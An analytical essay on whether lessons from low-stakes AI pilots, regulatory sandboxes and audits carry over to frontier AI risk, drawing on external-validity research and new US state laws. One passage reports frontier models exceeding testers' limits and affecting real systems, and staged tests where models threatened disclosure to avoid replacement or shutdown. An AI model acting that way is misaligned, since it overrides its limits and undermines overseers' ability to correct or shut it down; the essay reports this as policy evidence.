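# Whether governance lessons from low-stakes AI pilots apply to frontier model risks

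## What low-stakes AI pilots are and why frontier models may differ

Governments have mostly regulated artificial intelligence one use at a time. They have written rules for software that ranks job applicants, flags welfare claims, scores borrowers, reads medical scans or drives cars, and some of those rules have worked while others have failed. Since 2025, three US states have also passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because of concern that one could contribute to a disaster. Legislators now have to decide whether experience with the earlier rules should guide how they regulate frontier models. For example, if a city required employers to have an outside auditor check their hiring software for bias, and the audits found real faults, should the state put the same duty on companies that build frontier models? Should it do so if almost no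 employers had complied?

Illinois and California have made different choices about requiring audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits. California's bill would have required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likens the Illinois requirement to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. The strength of that analogy depends on how similar the two settings are.

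Pilots also differ in whether they test an AI product or a rule, which matters to the legislator. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes an example of each. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested products by pairing 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot that handled English questions safely leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. Spain tested rules by turning the duties that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems into practical compliance steps, to find the gaps before the duties applied in full. Its supervisory agency published guidance from the exercise in December 2025.

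Someone who wants to copy a rule needs evidence like that from the Spanish pilot. The Mandarin leak shows that multilingual testing is worth doing, but not that a law requiring it would make companies do it well. Even the Spanish pilot mainly shows whether firms can follow the duties, and it leaves open whether following them prevents harm.

### What makes a pilot low-stakes

A low-stakes pilot is a limited trial of an AI system, or of a rule for one, where each error does bounded harm and somebody can correct it before many more occur. This requires that people can see the harm and reverse it.

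Low-stakes pilots can still do serious harm to individuals. A faulty screening tool can keep someone out of work for a year, and a wrong decision about benefits can cost a family its home. Compensation may come late or never. "Low-stakes" means that society can absorb the error, find it and change course. Calling the harm "reversible" overstates how well the individual can recover from it.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined the term more precisely in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such situations, we care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

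The formal version has three quantities. An AI system makes T decisions in sequence. Call ρ the most that a single decision can cost, and k the latency, meaning the number of decisions that go by before developers can retrain the system on what happened. Christiano's goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within

O(ρk√T),

that is, within some constant multiple of ρk√T. Since the square root of T grows more slowly than T, a hundredfold increase in decisions raises this limit only tenfold, and the average loss per decision shrinks. But everything is scaled by ρk, the total damage that AI systems can do before anyone retrains them. If ρk isn't small beside the total value at stake, the bound is no comfort at all.

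Christiano was isolating a technical problem and didn't discuss regulators, but they can also use the product ρk if k is the number of decisions made before somebody notices and fixes a fault. If a hypothetical hiring tool's worst mistake costs an applicant $50,000 and a fault lasts for 200 decisions, the damage can't exceed $10 million. A rule that halves the time to detection halves that limit. Audits and incident reports can be very good value in such a setting.

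If the $50,000 were $1 billion, one decision would be enough to do the damage, and since k can't fall below one, faster detection after the event would no longer help. A rule whose good reputation comes from reducing k has little to offer here, unless the disaster builds up through earlier steps that somebody can catch. Otherwise, the rule has to lower ρ or prevent the bad decision.

Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the retraining process quickly or seize resources from people, because either would prevent the repair. Hiring software meets this condition so easily that nobody running a pilot would think to check it, but frontier models do need to be checked. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites recorded cases in which frontier models went beyond limits set by testers and affected real systems outside the test. It also describes tests,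 set in fictional companies, in which some models threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. These staged tests show that models can behave this way, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they would. The cases in which models exceeded testers' limits are harder to dismiss because they affected real systems.

Bounded harm per decision isn't sufficient either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go very badly if people can't understand what the AI is doing in each piece, so visibility has to be a separate requirement. This applies to simpler systems too. A welfare algorithm that makes modest errors for years without anyone noticing has a small ρ and an enormous k.

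### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and the new state laws

Frontier models are commonly defined by either computing power or performance. *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, a public database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead goes by performance, and includes any general-purpose system that trails the best ones by a year or less. A computing threshold is convenient for a law because developers can calculate operations in advance, but a fixed number becomes outdated as the technology advances. California therefore has its Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the definition. Both definitions are meant to cover general-purpose models at or near the highest level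 of capability at the time.

Catastrophic risk is, in general, the chance of very large harm. California's law draws the line at a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
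- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all current US state bills set similarly high thresholds, while the EU's approach also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm.

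The Californian definition is narrower than the worry behind it. It covers only a "single incident", which excludes the slow deterioration that Christiano describes. It also doesn't mention irreversibility, a large part of what makes these risks different from those of a pilot. People can rebuild a billion dollars' worth of property, but they may not be able to recall a stolen model or regain control of one that has escaped.

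Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any public release. Hiring software starts to cause harm when an employer uses it on applicants, so regulators are right to watch the market. Brundage and colleagues point out that a frontier model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. California's law uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties and covers "internal use" separately. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers send these summaries every three months by default, and the public doesn't see them.

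Three state laws now apply these ideas. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it imposes broadly similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds the annual independent audit, starting in 2028 according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Nobody yet has results from a mandatory audit of a frontier developer under these laws, so a legislator who wants evidence about audits has to look to other settings.

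### Two views of what small trials can teach

Many people who work on AI policy think small experiments are the best available source of regulatory knowledge. Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS report, calls the states laboratories of democracy and wants federal law to build on what they have tried. The OECD article describes supervised trials as a way to refine requirements before governments apply them at scale. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), opponents of a federal override of state AI laws similarly argue that experimentation is worth more than uniformity when a technology moves this fast.

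The best reason for this view is that attempts to predict risks without practical experience have a poor record. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that early steam train authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the boilers, which exploded. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues that some AI harms appear only in real use, and that no list of risks drawn up beforehand can reliably anticipate them. Waiting for certainty doesn't solve this, since harm can build up in the meantime.

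Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, wants states to test rules for the use of AI, in job recruiting among other areas, with measurable outcomes and expiry dates. Frazier argues that rules on how companies train models should be federal, because a company doesn't train a separate model for each state and one state's experiment would therefore bind the whole country. This objection concerns who should run the trial, and it leaves open whether evidence from hiring is a useful guide to frontier models.

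The opposing view is that frontier risks differ in kind, so success in small trials gives false comfort. Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly address immediate risks and leave a gap for rare, society-wide harms. Kolt holds that policymakers have a duty to address both these harms and immediate ones such as biased lending algorithms. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the market-leaning American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that ordinary risk management is probably satisfactory for older, rule-based AI but insufficient to prevent truly unexpected harms from generative models.

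*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI differs from more familiar risks because nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so there is no definite set of harms to assign probabilities to. When a regulator asks whether a new drug damages the liver, by contrast, everyone already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and trials can estimate how likely it is at a given dose. The paper also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Judging frontier risks only by a run of successful pilots would be an example.

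The authorities feared the wrong thing about steam trains, but engineers could learn from railway failures because each one was contained and visible. An exploding boiler killed the people near it and left wreckage to study. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) summarises a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, which fears that the worst AI failures could be too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from.

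Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes can be undone. Frazier warns that misguided AI laws may have irreversible effects, because they entrench the largest firms and because legislatures seldom repeal what they have passed. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing on interest.co.nz, argues that regulators will make mistakes but can correct them, whereas the consequences of rushing the technology may not be correctable. Rogoff seems right about the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic, because they can't be reversed, while a legislature can repeal a bad audit rule, even if slowly. Frazier's concern still applies to rules that do little to prevent such outcomes, and legislators don't know whether a borrowed rule is one of them.

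The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest, because hardly anyone rejects borrowing from other fields altogether. Carpenter and colleagues say that traditional risk regulation fits frontier AI badly "without significant adaptation", but they propose adapting an exercise from terrorism insurance. In that exercise, US insurers estimate their losses from an invented attack, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers to adopt auditing practices from more mature industries, and quickly. What the legislator should do about a particular rule depends on how far frontier developers differ from the pilot setting, which a general verdict for or against pilots wouldn't capture. The relevant differences are in the harms at stake, the incentives of developers, auditors and regulators, and how quickly the models'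 capabilities advance beyond the evidence about them.

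## Stating a lesson so that it can be tested in a new setting

"Audits work" is too vague to check against the differences between a pilot and the frontier. It leaves out who audited what and what the result was, so almost any later finding would fit it. The legislator's first step is to rewrite it as a causal claim that includes a rule, the population that has to follow it, an outcome, and the conditions the rule needs to work.

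For hiring software, the claim might be that requiring employers who screen applicants with software to publish a yearly bias audit leads them to remove unfair differences in selection rates, provided that an enforcer can tell which employers use such software. This claim could easily be false, even in the city that adopted the rule. But the legislator can now ask whether frontier developers resemble those employers, and whether an enforcer could see which developers were breaking the rule.

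The claim should also give the size of the effect, or at least its direction. "Audits reduce faults" is more likely to hold elsewhere than "audits reduce faults by a quarter", because the second also requires the reduction to be a particular size. The direction may be enough to justify a cheap rule, but an expensive one needs some estimate of the size.

Internal validity concerns whether the rule made any difference in the pilot itself. This has to be settled first, because if the rule had no effect there, there is no success to copy. External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another.

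### Four ways in which settings differ

Researchers usually divide external validity into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. This breakdown appears in *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance. A governance pilot can differ from the frontier on all four dimensions.

One difference between settings is the population a rule covers. A city's hiring rule covers many employers, plenty of which bought their software, while a frontier law covers a few companies that build the models themselves. An average over many employers may be a good guide to the next hundred, but it's a poor guide to a group so small that one company's refusal could decide the result.

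The treatment is the rule itself, and rules with the same name can require different work. A bias audit of hiring software can consist mostly of comparing selection rates between groups, using records the employer already has. An auditor of a frontier developer may have to judge whether the company follows its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, which involves far more discretion.

Low-stakes pilots measure what can be counted, such as faults found or reports filed. Legislators want fewer disasters, which these pilots can't measure because none occur in them. Applying a pilot's lesson to frontier models therefore requires a separate argument that finding more faults makes a disaster less likely.

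Context covers everything around the rule, including the enforcer's powers, the other laws in force, the date and the scale, which can change how people behave. EGAP gives the example of a training scheme that gets a few workers into skilled jobs. If the government trains everyone, there may not be enough skilled jobs, and the benefit shrinks even though the training is as good as before. Audits could also work less well at scale if the pilot used the few people who are good at them.

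### Correcting for a known difference

Researchers can sometimes correct for a difference between settings by calculation, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is possible. They call a causal effect transportable if it can be calculated for the target setting from the original experiment and observations of the target, without repeating the experiment.

Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the calculation takes the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weights it by that group's share of New York's population:

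P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and Σz means summing over the age groups. do(x) means somebody imposed the treatment, as an experimenter or a legislature does, instead of letting people choose it.

The same formula works for rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule cuts defects in AI systems by 30% where enforcement is strong and by 5% where it is weak, and that all firms start with the same number of defects. Enforcement is strong for 80% of firms in the pilot but only 10% in the target. The overall reductions are then:

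- pilot: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- target: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%

A legislator who copied the headline figure of 25% would expect more than three times the real benefit. Splitting the result by enforcement also shows how to increase that benefit, since strong enforcement for half the target's firms would raise the reduction to 17.5%.

This assumes that z itself changes the effect. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Language skill doesn't change how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to go with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result is wrong. The recorded data can look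 identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why language skill differs between the cities.

Measures of regulation can be proxies like this too. Suppose the pilot recorded fines instead of the strength of enforcement. A setting may have few fines because enforcement is weak or because firms comply for fear of the enforcer, and reweighting by fines would treat both cases the same.

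The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. Enforcement might be strong before a new rule takes effect and weak a year later because the rule gave the enforcer too much work. The legislator would then need the share of firms under strong enforcement after the rule takes effect, which is harder to predict.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing the causes as a diagram and marking each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it is the same in both, and somebody should be ready to defend that. If every mechanism is marked, nothing from the experiment carries over.

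### Conditions that the pilot never contained

Reweighting can only use effects that the pilot measured. Suppose that in the target, again with invented numbers, enforcement is strong for 10% of the cases that the rule covers and weak for 30%. In the other 60%, nobody outside the company can see a violation at all, perhaps because it involves a model that only employees use. If e is the rule's effect in those hidden cases, the overall reduction is

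0.1 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.6 × e = 4.5% + 0.6e.

The pilot had no hidden cases, so it can't be used to estimate e, and neither could a pilot ten times as large that also had none. If the rule works as well in hidden cases as under strong enforcement, the total is 22.5%. If it does nothing in hidden cases, the total is 4.5%. If it leads companies to stop writing problems down, so that defects in hidden cases rise by 10%, the total is −1.5% and the rule does harm.

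Economists use the term "external overlap" for the requirement that every kind of case in the target setting had some chance of being in the original sample. I expect most borrowed AI rules to have trouble meeting this requirement, because a low-stakes pilot excludes catastrophic harm by design.

### Two failures that researchers measured

Even large trials of a simple programme can mislead people about how it will work at the next site. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied letters that the company Opower sent to American households, using 111 randomised trials that covered 8.6 million households. The letters compared each household's electricity use with its neighbours' and offered tips for saving energy, and they were much the same everywhere.

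In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on those 508,000 households to predict the average effect at the next 101 sites, using two methods to correct for differences such as house size and electric heating. The actual average was 1.26%, and the predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. For a national programme, errors of that size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. One correction raised the estimate even though the real effect was lower, because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings in the early trials.

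The early sites were unusual in ways that made the letters work better. Utilities in richer, more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and got smaller effects. An earlier experiment with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb found effects three to six times larger than those of the first ten trials.

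AI pilots probably have the same bias, since the firms and agencies that volunteer to try a rule first are likely the ones most willing to make it work. But that's no reason to give up on trials, because Allcott found that trial results from other sites predicted the effect at a given site better than non-experimental estimates from that site did.

In Kenya, the effect of hiring extra teachers on short contracts depended on which organisation ran the programme. Schools could in theory renew the contracts only for teachers who performed well, and earlier trials run by charities had found that such teachers improved learning. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 state schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, one got a teacher through the charity World Vision, and one got a teacher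 on the same contract through the government.

Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread) in the World Vision schools and by about 0.02 in the government schools, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference depends on adjusting for the schools' earlier scores, which happened to be higher in the government group. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, too close to tell apart. Bold and colleagues had good reason to adjust, because they found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random assignment, but the size of the gap is less certain than the adjusted figures suggest.

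Their explanation is partly political. During the experiment, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Surveys suggest that the dispute made teachers in the government group doubt that their jobs depended on performance. A small pilot run by a charity would have provoked none of this opposition. Teachers in the government group were also paid later, and their schools got fewer monitoring visits. Bold and colleagues add that governments have successfully scaled up other charity programmes, such as deworming, so failure isn't inevitable.

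For a legislator, the Kenyan result is the more worrying of the two. The contracts were identical and schools were randomly assigned to the organisations, yet the policy seems to have stopped working when a different body ran it. Copying the text of an audit law may likewise fail to reproduce whatever made the law work.

### Mapping the mechanism link by link

Neither failure would have been easy to predict from the pilot's average result. Martin Williams, a public policy scholar, proposes looking at the steps by which a policy is supposed to work. The method, which Williams (2017), in *External validity and policy adaptation*, calls mechanism mapping, has five steps:

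1. Write down the chain of causes from the policy's inputs to its final outcome.
2. Under each link, write the assumption about the setting that the link needs.
3. Compare each assumption with the facts in the target setting.
4. Change the policy wherever an assumption fails.
5. Repeat the exercise for the changed policy, in more detail.

Williams illustrates it with a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, in India, which improved the health of mothers and infants. In the 1990s a project funded mainly by the World Bank copied its design exactly in Bangladesh, where it had little effect. The map shows where the chain broke:

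| Link in the chain | What it assumes | Did it hold in Bangladesh? |
|---|---|---|
| The government funds the programme | Money and suitable workers are available | Yes |
| Staff buy food and train workers | Purchasing, transport and training are adequate | Yes |
| Workers deliver food and advice | Both reach the right mothers in time | Yes |
| Mothers learn about nutrition | They can attend sessions and trust the advice | Yes |
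| Mothers and infants eat the extra food | Mothers control how the household shares food | No |
| Their nutrition improves | More food improves nutrition | Yes |

In rural Bangladesh, men usually did the shopping and the women's mothers-in-law decided who ate what. Mothers learned what the programme taught them, but most of the extra food went to other relatives. One remedy would be to advise husbands and mothers-in-law as well, through home visits. That would need more money and perhaps different workers, and families would have to trust the visitors, so in the fifth step the analyst goes through the process again.

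The same exercise works for an audit rule. For the rule to work, the law has to identify the companies it covers, and those companies have to hire independent, competent auditors. The auditors need enough access to find serious faults, the company has to fix them, and the fixes have to lower the risk the law addresses. A pilot with hiring software can provide evidence about the earlier steps. It can't show whether fixing what auditors find makes a catastrophe less likely, because the hiring software couldn't have caused one. If auditors turn out to have too little access, the legislator can require companies to let them see internal models, but then has to ask whether the auditors can keep what they see secure.

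Williams describes the method as a way to structure judgement and doesn't claim that it can determine whether a policy will work. The Bangladesh map is easier to draw now that everyone knows which link failed. Someone planning the project might have left household food decisions off the map, and a legislator could miss a link in the same way. Still, people with local knowledge can point out what's missing from a written chain, which they can't do with a slogan.

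According to *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams, 2020), how much to change a borrowed policy depends on the strength and relevance of the evidence from elsewhere, weighed against the policymaker's knowledge of the local setting. Strong, relevant evidence favours copying the policy, while good local knowledge favours adapting it or inventing a new one. Legislators face difficulties with both for frontier AI, since the outside evidence comes from quite different settings and the developers hold much of the local knowledge.

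### Arguments from history

Where nobody has run a relevant trial, policymakers often turn to history. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did this for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had asked for advice on governing AI. They drew on three main cases:

- Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed doubt. A settlement in 1998 required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The lesson is to require companies to disclose risks and to have someone independent check what they say.
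- ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Outside assessment of the risks might have led to earlier action.
- The internet's early designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses proved hard to remove later. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected 5% to 10% of all connected computers within a day. The lesson is to build in safety early.

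Shorter examples cover pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where regulation and industry coexisted well.

Unlike the Kenyan experiment, historical cases don't provide a measured effect that can be reweighted for AI. For example, we can't compare the tobacco industry with a second one under compulsory disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on moments when they thought regulation could have changed the outcome. That makes their reasoning clear, but whether regulation would have changed it remains a judgement.

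The choice of cases also matters. Some commenters on the draft said it mostly described policy successes and left out failures, which resembles the problem with Opower's early sites. Others objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. The final report says it doesn't assume AI companies have the same motives. It also points out that people can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt but can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

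The sharpest criticism was of the internet case and came from the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars at Georgia Tech. The group called the draft's talk of a missed opportunity to secure the internet anachronistic. In 1975 the internet protocol was still six years away and personal computers weren't in ordinary use. The draft said that researchers had identified the weaknesses behind the 1988 worm "decades earlier", which would mean 1968 or before, but its main evidence was a 1976 article on computer crime that blamed disorganised operating systems. In the group's view, regulators couldn't have known what to secure, and early controls would mostly have protected telephone companies and other incumbents.

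The critics are right about the dates, and the final report kept the "decades earlier" wording. Their own alternative history, in which early regulation spoils the internet, is just as untested. Both sides accept that early choices are hard to undo, but they disagree about whether anyone can know enough at that stage to choose well. What people knew about computers in 1975 can't settle that for AI. Evidence about the models themselves is more useful. The final report cites OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, a kind of specific warning that nobody had about the internet in 1975.

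The tobacco case holds up better, but it also depends on a condition. Compulsory disclosure could have helped because the companies already had the damaging findings. The lesson should apply to a frontier developer that knows about a danger and keeps quiet. It is much less useful when the developer hasn't found the danger, because there is nothing to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues think this happens. They argue that developers alone can't fully understand the technology's risks, and they recommend outside evaluation as well as disclosure.

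## Checking what the pilot proved: regulatory sandboxes

A precisely stated lesson can still be wrong about the pilot it came from, so the second step is to check the pilot's internal validity. The legislator needs to find out which outcome the researchers measured, what they compared it with and how the participants joined.

Regulatory sandboxes are a good example because governments copied them long before anyone had evaluated them. In a sandbox, firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. People who propose sandboxes for AI often say that they worked in finance, which could mean that firms raised more money, regulators wrote better rules or customers suffered less harm. There is solid evidence only that firms raised more money.

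### How a sandbox runs

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first sandbox in November 2015, opened it to applications in 2016 and admitted the first firms that November. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, describe four stages:

1. A firm applies with a plan for testing its product.
2. The FCA selects firms that offer consumers something new and need its help. They must also have safeguards, including a way to compensate customers.
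3. A case officer helps the firm design the test and obtain a restricted authorisation. The firm then tries the product on a limited set of customers and reports regularly to the FCA.
4. After six months the firm submits a final report and leaves. Many firms then apply for permanent authorisation.

The limit on customers keeps the stakes low. Suppose a faulty product costs each customer £200. If the firm tests it on 500 people, the total loss can't exceed £100,000, whereas a launch to 500,000 people could cost £100 million.

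The idea has since spread to AI. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, up from 31 in the think tank's 2025 mapping, though some of that rise may come from a more thorough search. The count includes schemes such as Japan's, where AI is one of several technologies that firms can test. It also includes sandboxes that aren't mainly for testing rules. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* lists 46 as regulatory, 15 as operational (they mainly provide data or testing facilities) and 13 as hybrids, which leaves 16 without a stated type.

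Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2027. When negotiators provisionally agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

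The EU AI Act's chapter *Measures in Support of Innovation*, which contains Article 57, sets out a process similar to the FCA's. The company agrees on a plan with the authority, then tests its system before putting it on the market. The authority can suspend the test if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but it faces no administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

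Under these rules, the public can read an exit report only if both the company and the authority agree, so embarrassing reports will probably stay private. But authorities must write annual reports covering incidents and lessons learnt, and publish either the reports or abstracts of them.

### What researchers measured in the UK

Cornelli and colleagues asked whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped young financial technology firms raise capital. The FCA chose the firms, so comparing participants with all other firms would have confused the sandbox's effect with the FCA's skill at picking promising ones. The researchers instead made two narrower comparisons, using funding data from 2014 to 2019. In one, they took 56 firms that all entered at some point and compared those already in with those waiting for a later round. In the other, they matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered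 but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry, an estimated $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, half the 6.1% average. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and had faded after about two years. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports better survival rates and more patenting.

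The direction of this result is more reliable than the 15% figure. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. The resulting percentage depends partly on the units, so measuring in dollars can give a different answer from measuring in millions of dollars. The researchers report that other methods of handling the zeros supported their findings. The result for the chance of raising any money does not have this problem.

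A second study casts some doubt on whether taking part improved firms' performance. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that sandbox firms outperformed similar firms outside, but found no evidence that they did better after the sandbox than before it. We would expect this if the FCA mostly picked firms that were already stronger. But the fundraising comparison had only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matches, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study also found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in the same industry and other start-ups there raised more money.

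The studies disagree about why sandbox firms did well, but both define doing well as business success. Cornelli and colleagues think that acceptance by the FCA reassured investors and that case officers made regulation easier to navigate. Their evidence is that the effects were larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. A frontier developer that already raises billions needs little help of either kind, so even the best-supported finding about sandboxes is a poor reason to build one for frontier models.

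### Looking for evidence about harm

Cornelli and colleagues say that it was too early to assess the effect on consumers or financial stability. Five years later, the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed a decade of sandboxes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2025) and found that the evidence still consisted mostly of funding and patent figures. The published version of the main study also warns that its results don't necessarily show that sandboxes benefit society overall.

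Even with good data, it would be hard to tell whether a sandbox reduces harm, because the regulator selects the firms that enter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all firms are careful and half are careless, and that 2% of the careful firms' products harm customers, compared with 20% of the careless firms' products. The rate for the whole market is 11%. If the regulator admits only careful firms, the rate inside the sandbox will be 2% even if its supervision does nothing. The FCA requires safeguards as a condition of entry, so a low rate of harm among its participants would prove very little about the effect of its supervision. A regulator with more qualified applicants than places could solve this by admitting firms by lottery and later comparing the losses of customers at admitted firms with those at firms that lost the draw.

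No published evaluation of an AI sandbox appears to have made a comparison like that. Spain's pilot produced compliance guidance, and Singapore's testers found specific faults in products. Norway's sandbox focuses on how privacy law applies to AI, while the UK's AI Airlock lets developers of medical AI work with the regulator on the evidence their devices need. Schemes like these can show where a rule is unclear or a product breaks. To show that they reduce harm, an evaluation would need data on what happened to people who used similar products that never went through a sandbox.

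The closest thing to a study of rule quality is discouraging. Doug Sarro, a law professor whose work Allen cites, examined how Canadian securities regulators handled crypto trading platforms. The regulators kept supervising platforms under sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left. They also tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar risk from traditional securities, or after it had hurt consumers badly enough to attract public attention. His work covers one industry in one country and has no comparison group, so it can't show how sandboxes usually perform. But a legislator who hopes a sandbox will provide early warning of unfamiliar dangers should give it more weight than any figure about venture capital.

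Better evidence may be coming, because EU member states have agreed on common principles for sandboxes, including assessing their impact (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 4 December 2026). But the principles are a recommendation, and Divissenko (2026) notes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's proposal for them was non-binding.

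### The argument over sandboxes

Supporters can accept all this and still favour sandboxes. Allen quotes Wolf-Georg Ringe, another law professor, who argues that sandboxes speed up innovation, adapt faster than legislation, protect consumers during tests and let regulators and firms learn from each other. The OECD makes similar claims. The legislator can check the premise behind each claim separately.

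One premise of sandboxes is that regulators learn things from a product in use that they wouldn't learn from documents. The chatbot that leaked confidential information in Mandarin supports this. Allen objects that participants volunteer, which skews what regulators see. A firm that has designed its product to comply with the law has no reason to apply, and neither does one that claims the law doesn't cover it. Yet enforcers often most need to understand the firms that dispute the law's reach. The OECD recommends incentives to attract a wider mix of participants, but these are unlikely to bring in a company that wants to avoid attention.

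Regulators can often learn without a sandbox, although supporters assume that they need one. Allen cites a 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. An office that advises firms can often answer such questions more cheaply. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Allen's argument is persuasive, since even the Mandarin leak came to light through skilled testing, and the OECD's account mentions no legal waiver that made the test possible. A waiver is clearly necessary only where the law would otherwise forbid the test, as when a firm can't sell a financial product without authorisation.

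It is harder to judge whether the learning leads to better rules. The OECD acknowledges that turning sandbox results into regulatory improvements remains difficult even in Korea, despite its long experience with sandboxes. It also says that sandboxes without clear measures of impact risk becoming isolated experiments. Allen adds that regulators who want "their" firms to succeed may be reluctant to share what they learn. When an international network of financial regulators tried to run tests across borders, it received 38 applications, and two firms reached live testing.

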